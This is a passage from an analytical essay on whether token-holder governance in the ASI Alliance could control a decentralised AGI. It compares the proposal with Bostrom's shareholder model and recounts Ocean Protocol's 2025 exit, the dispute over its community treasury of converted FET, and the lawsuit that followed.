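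Suppose token holders vote to retrain a medical model that gives dangerous advice. The contract can record the decision, stop payments to the developer or remove the service from the network's list, but it can't retrain the model. The developer has to agree to do that, and the server's owner has to install the result. If the developer has other customers, losing the network's payments might not matter much.

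The Alliance's projects largely run their AI off the blockchain. Mafrur (2025) reviewed the designs and business models of ten leading AI tokens, including FET, AGIX and OCEAN, in *AI-Based Crypto Tokens*. SingularityNET's AI services run on external servers, and the blockchain handles discovery and payment. Fetch.ai's agents also run off the chain and use it mainly for payments and identity checks. Only one of the ten projects, Cortex, ran its AI on the blockchain, and it has found few users.

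Customers therefore have to trust that a provider ran the model it promised. Mafrur notes that projects hold back payments or publish reputation scores to discourage cheating, but neither can guarantee a correct answer. He also finds that many of the services resemble ordinary centralised ones with token payments and voting added. His paper reviews designs and doesn't measure who controls each system, but the design matters here because token holders can't enforce a vote on a computer that doesn't have to follow the blockchain's instructions.

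ASI:Chain, the Alliance's planned blockchain for AI agents, might narrow this gap. Goertzel told DL News that its contracts, written in Hyperon's programming language MeTTa, could carry out reasoning and planning on the chain. If an important part of an AGI ran inside such contracts, voters could change that part's rules as directly as they change a token's supply. Any large neural networks the AGI relied on would probably still run off the chain.

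Asked how the design supports democratic AGI, Goertzel gave DL News three kinds of safeguard:

- Delegated proof of stake, in which token holders choose the validators. This is an election, but for the people who process transactions, and tokens determine the votes.
- Time locks, which delay a change so that people can inspect it before it takes effect.
- Formal verification, which means proving before a program runs that it has certain properties. Someone still has to choose the properties, and "treats people well" is very hard to write as one.

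Goertzel did not list the decisions that would go to a vote. The abstract of his SCaLE talk mentions only "key system upgrades", which could mean changes to the AGI's goals or only to the blockchain's software.

The chain is also unfinished. A public DevNet, a version for developers to experiment with, opened in November 2025, according to ASI Alliance's *ASI:Chain DevNet Launches With New Infrastructure for Autonomous Agents* (2025). In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz's *ASI Alliance's ASI:Chain DevNet* (2026) gave late 2026 or early 2027 as the target for the mainnet, the version for real use. The mainnet does not seem to have launched by early December 2026.

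### Are companies any better?

Defenders of token voting can fairly reply that the public does not elect the boards of AI laboratories, and that shareholders also vote according to their wealth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts this inequality in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), which proposes that one or more companies develop AGI, people and governments around the world buy shares in them, and the host government sets safety rules.

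He concedes that people in poor countries would each have very little influence, but asks "compared to what?" He mainly compares this with a project that the US government owns. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to almost 1, when one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. If they had equal stakes in the project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates the figure for global share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal.

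This is a good argument against assuming that government ownership is more inclusive, but it is weaker as an argument about control, because votes needn't be proportional to shares. In Bostrom's example, founders might get special shares with 1,000 votes each, while ordinary shares have one. The holders of 100,000 special shares, about 0.1% of the company, would then have as many votes as the holders of 100 million ordinary shares.

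Tokens share the main attraction of Bostrom's model, which is that people almost anywhere can buy in. But he wants to rely on property law and corporate institutions that already work, because he doubts that a scheme invented for AGI would hold up under pressure. Shareholders, unlike FET holders, can usually replace directors and sue them for breach of duty.

His model also gives people without shares some influence. The host government can forbid a dangerous product or halt development, and its citizens can vote that government out, each with one vote regardless of wealth. Foreigners have to rely on their own governments' regulations, shareholdings and diplomacy. If Goertzel's network put AGI beyond any government's control, people without tokens would lose the influence they have through governments.

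## What did Ocean Protocol's exit show about how the Alliance was governed?

The Alliance had its first serious dispute in October 2025. Directors, exchanges, lawyers and unidentified holders of wallet keys made nearly all the important decisions, and token holders made almost none.

By then the Alliance had its own company, Superintelligence Alliance Ltd, whose members could appoint directors to its board. On 9 October the Ocean Protocol Foundation withdrew its directors and resigned its membership. Its reasons, which The Block reported, were mostly about money. Ocean said it had secured funding for its future work and wanted to manage its own token again. It planned to spend part of the profits from companies spun out of its technology on buying OCEAN and "burning" it, or permanently destroying the tokens, to reduce the supply. It also invited exchanges to relist OCEAN.

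Ocean was more critical elsewhere. In *Beyond the Token Merger*, an apparently machine-written analysis from July 2026, Hayes quotes Ocean's complaint that the Alliance's governance was "administratively heavy, slow" and put show ahead of useful products. Ocean also said that Fetch.ai had pressed it to convert all the OCEAN in its treasury into FET, and that it refused because an independent third party owned the treasury. Fetch.ai and SingularityNET dispute this.

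The Alliance first replied mildly, writing on X that "transitions are natural". Its directors were harsher in *From the Board of Directors of Superintelligence Alliance LTD*, where they took the preliminary view that Ocean had breached its contracts with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET. They particularly objected to Ocean promoting a separate listing for OCEAN. The board sought legal advice about compensation and suspended the bridge that converted OCEAN into FET.

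That suspension affected people who had no part in the exit. Their 37,334 addresses still held about 270 million OCEAN. The board did not hold a vote before stopping them from converting it, even though the partners had promised they could do so at any time.

The board did consider a vote on what to do with about 110 million FET that had not yet gone into the bridge. It asked its lawyers whether "the ASI Community" could make that decision, including whether to burn the tokens. At the merger rate, 110 million FET would pay for about 254 million OCEAN, or nearly all that remained unconverted. If FET holders had been the voters, they could have raised the value of their own tokens by destroying the ones set aside for OCEAN holders.

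### The 286 million FET

The larger quarrel was about tokens that Ocean had reserved for its community. In May 2023 it put 719.1 million OCEAN, 51% of the supply, into a multisig, a wallet that needs several keyholders to sign each transaction. According to ASI Alliance's *To the ASI & Ocean Communities*, Ocean's technical note at the time described these tokens as "for community incentives". The three founding members repeated that purpose in their April 2024 joint merger plan.

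Ocean says that in June 2025 the oceanDAO collective set up a Cayman Islands entity called Ocean Expeditions and transferred its assets there. On 1 July, about 661 million OCEAN from the community wallet became FET. CryptoSlate's *Crypto’s flagship AI project fractures* gives the exact figures from a later court complaint, and they can be checked against the merger rate:

661,218,319 OCEAN × 0.433226 = 286,456,967.47 FET

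According to the complaint, the conversion produced 286,456,967.46 FET, so the wallet received the same rate as any other OCEAN holder. Both sides date the conversion to July 2025, a year after conversions began. Some news reports, including one by Yellow, instead place it before the merger, which would make it look as if Ocean had prepared to cash in ahead of its partners.

Bubblemaps (2025), a company that maps blockchain transfers, then traced the FET. Unchained reported, citing Bubblemaps' data, that the holders split the tokens across different addresses and had sent nearly 270 million of them, worth about $120 million, to the exchange Binance or a private trading firm by 14 October. Bruce Pon of Ocean denied that spreading a treasury across 30 wallets was wrong.

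Sending tokens to an exchange does not prove that anyone sold them. The court complaint alleges sales of about 263 million FET, which is hard to reconcile with Ocean's statement that Ocean Expeditions had raised about $22.4 million. At the average value of about $0.44 per token implied by Bubblemaps' figures, selling only about 50 million FET would have raised that amount. Ocean Expeditions might have kept the rest on the exchange or swapped it for other assets, or the $22.4 million might leave out some of the proceeds. Blockchain records can't show which explanation is right, because Binance records trades between its customers in its own accounts.

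### Whose tokens were they?

Ocean's foundation bases its case on the claim that neither oceanDAO nor Ocean Expeditions signed the merger agreement, Okoth (2025) reported in *Ocean Protocol Denies Token Theft Allegations as ASI Alliance Rift Deepens*. It says Ocean Expeditions is an independent body that holds the treasury for the community's benefit and owes the Alliance nothing. Ocean called the accusations by Humayun Sheikh of Fetch.ai, the Alliance's chairman, "false, misleading, and libelous", and said Fetch.ai was the one in breach because it had not paid 110.9 million FET into the conversion bridge.

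The merger terms partly support Ocean, because they left each member's treasury separate, as Mayer Brown noted, and gave FET holders no general claim to Ocean's assets.

The Alliance doubted that Ocean Expeditions was really separate. Pon, Ocean's co-founder, was its sole director and one of its keyholders. In its open note, the Alliance asked:

- what oceanDAO had voted on since it stopped giving out grants
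- who had chosen the keyholders, and how anyone could remove them
- who ultimately owned Ocean Expeditions
- whether the community had approved the conversion or the later sales.

These are only questions, but a working DAO could have answered the first and last by pointing to its votes. Sheikh, the Alliance's chairman, offered $250,000 to anyone who could identify oceanDAO's signatories, so he apparently did not know who controlled roughly a tenth of all FET.

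The Alliance had also vouched for oceanDAO, describing Ocean on the ASI Alliance website as governed by its global community, with OCEAN holders voting on project funding and roadmap decisions. The Alliance publicly questioned whether those votes took place only after the tokens had moved.

Ocean may be right that Ocean Expeditions never signed the merger agreement, and the Alliance may also be right that the community had no say over the tokens, because a body can be independent of a foundation without being answerable to anyone else. If Ocean broke a promise about community rewards, this most directly harmed the people who would have earned them, such as data suppliers, and many of those people may never have owned FET.

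The keyholders could also have used their 286 million FET to vote. If they had staked it on Fetch.ai's chain, they could have outvoted everyone who took part in the first merger vote in April 2024, when 247.5 million FET was voted. They seem to have preferred to move it to exchanges.

### Why did FET fall?

By late October 2025, FET had fallen 92% from its March 2024 high, according to Okoth. The board blamed Ocean's exit for part of the damage, and the plaintiffs in the court case blame the sales, which they put at more than 10% of the tokens then in circulation. Ocean accused SingularityNET and Fetch.ai of depressing the price with their own token issuance and sales. Issuance alone is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because the merger plan required Fetch.ai to create new FET. Sales from the partners' treasuries would be more relevant, and analysts could look for them in the same public records.

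The timing rules out Ocean's community tokens as the main cause of FET's overall fall in price. The merger announcement valued FET at about $2.89. Bubblemaps valued the 286 million FET from the conversion at $191 million, or about $0.67 each. If that was the price on the day of conversion, FET had already fallen 77% before any of these tokens could be sold as FET.

The price then fell a further 56%, to $0.2954 by 16 October. Sales on the alleged scale probably contributed, but the wider cryptocurrency market also crashed on 10 October, the day after Ocean left, when Donald Trump threatened new tariffs on China. FET had fallen only 3.8% on news of the exit. It lost over 10% when Fetch.ai pursued legal action, according to The Defiant's *FET Drops Over 10% as Fetchai Pushes Legal Action Against Ocean Protocol*, so the public fight may have hurt holders more than the resignation did.

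### The lawsuit, and Goertzel's response

Sheikh soon promised to pay for a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everyone with a similar loss, in three or more jurisdictions. Okoth (2025), in *Ocean Protocol's Sudden Exit from ASI Alliance Triggers Legal Action*, reported on 16 October that Sheikh had asked FET holders to gather evidence of their losses. On 23 October he offered to drop the claims if the tokens were returned. The news site Cointelegraph reported the next day that Ocean would return about $120 million in FET. But on 27 October Ocean again said that the tokens belonged to Ocean Expeditions, and the settlement evidently failed.

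On 4 November, Fetch Compute, a company on Fetch.ai's side, and three token holders sued the foundation, Ocean Expeditions, oceanDAO, Pon, Trent McConaghy and Christina Pon in federal court in New York. Their claims include fraud, conspiracy and breach of contract. According to CryptoSlate, the plaintiffs say Ocean promised that smart contracts would distribute the community tokens as rewards, and that this promise was central to the votes approving the merger. If they are right, FET and AGIX holders voted on terms that one partner later ignored, and their only remedy was to sue.

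Ocean's lawyer, Preston Byrne, said that the lawsuit seemed "designed for consumption on social media" and unlikely to succeed in court. In February 2026 the founders and oceanDAO asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that a Manhattan court had no jurisdiction over defendants based in Romania and Germany, or over a decentralised organisation, according to Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al*. The case appears to have been neither decided nor settled by early December 2026. Coin Bureau's *Ocean Protocol Review 2026* (2026) reports that Ocean has moved on to a peer-to-peer computing network and that its token has a much narrower role than before.

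Goertzel was the Alliance's chief executive but seems to have said little about the split. In a prepared statement to CryptoSlate, he said he was "very unpleasantly surprised" by some of Ocean's actions but would leave the legal side to the lawyers, and that the Alliance was still moving "powerfully" toward decentralised AGI. He did not discuss what the split meant for his view that decentralised networks can govern AGI.

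### Who made the decisions?

| Decision | Who made it | Role of token holders |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the merger (2024) | FET and AGIX holders, alongside the foundations | Voted |
| Convert OCEAN into FET | Each holder; keyholders for the community wallet | Individual choice, but no known vote on the community's tokens |
| Move the community's FET to Binance and a trading firm (2025) | Keyholders | No known vote |
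| Leave the Alliance | Ocean Protocol Foundation | No reported vote |
| Suspend the conversion bridge | Board of Superintelligence Alliance Ltd | None |
| Stop accepting OCEAN deposits through Ethereum | Binance | None |
| Burn about 110 million FET | Nobody yet; the board sought legal advice | Possible vote |
| Sue over the community tokens | Fetch Compute and three holders, through their lawyers | Three individuals joined the case |

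Some of these would be strange to put to a vote. Nobody expects Binance's customers to decide which deposits it accepts, and FET holders shouldn't be able to force an independent foundation to stay. A vote on the community wallet would have made more sense, because Ocean had set those tokens aside for the community and the Alliance had said the community was in charge.

Defenders of the Alliance can point out that anyone could see the conversion and follow the tokens from wallet to wallet, without a court order or a leak. Investors in an ordinary private company can rarely follow its money this way. But the records identified wallets, not their owners, which is why Sheikh offered a reward. Publicity helped people complain about the transfers but did not stop them. Bubblemaps published its findings on 21 October, almost four months after the conversion, when most of the FET had already reached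 Binance or the trading firm.

The other defence is that Ocean could leave. Fetch.ai said after the exit that the Alliance had always been built on "voluntary cooperation". No partner could take over Ocean's software or staff, and people who had kept their OCEAN still owned it. This protects against the kind of central control Goertzel fears, but it worked better for the foundation than for small holders. The foundation left with its organisation intact, while the board closed the bridge that small holders might have wanted to use.

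### From a treasury to an AGI

The dispute was over money, not an AI system, so we can't learn from it whether a decentralised network would notice a dangerous AGI, or whether its members would cooperate better if lives were at stake. Companies with ordinary boards and shareholders also end up in court over ownership.

Ocean's exit is still relevant to Goertzel's proposal, because the Alliance struggled even with a treasury, which is relatively easy to govern with a blockchain. Ocean could have locked the community's OCEAN in a contract that released it only as rewards. A multisig checks only whether enough keyholders have signed, not why they want the money. So a supporter of crypto governance could fairly say that the Alliance's members used too little of the technology. But such a contract is harder to apply to an AGI, because it can detect a payment to the wrong address much more easily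 than a harmful change to a model.

Goertzel also can't easily dismiss the split as only about money. In his own theory, minds and organisations usually go wrong because they struggle with others over limited resources. An AGI network would have to divide computing power and income among its members, and the sums could be far larger than $120 million.

The lawsuit is also a small example of the liability problem with decentralised AGI. More than three months after it began, the two sides were still arguing about whether the court could hear a case against people in two other countries and an organisation with no clear location. A court can order compensation for lost tokens years later, but it would need to act much faster to stop an AGI that was causing harm.
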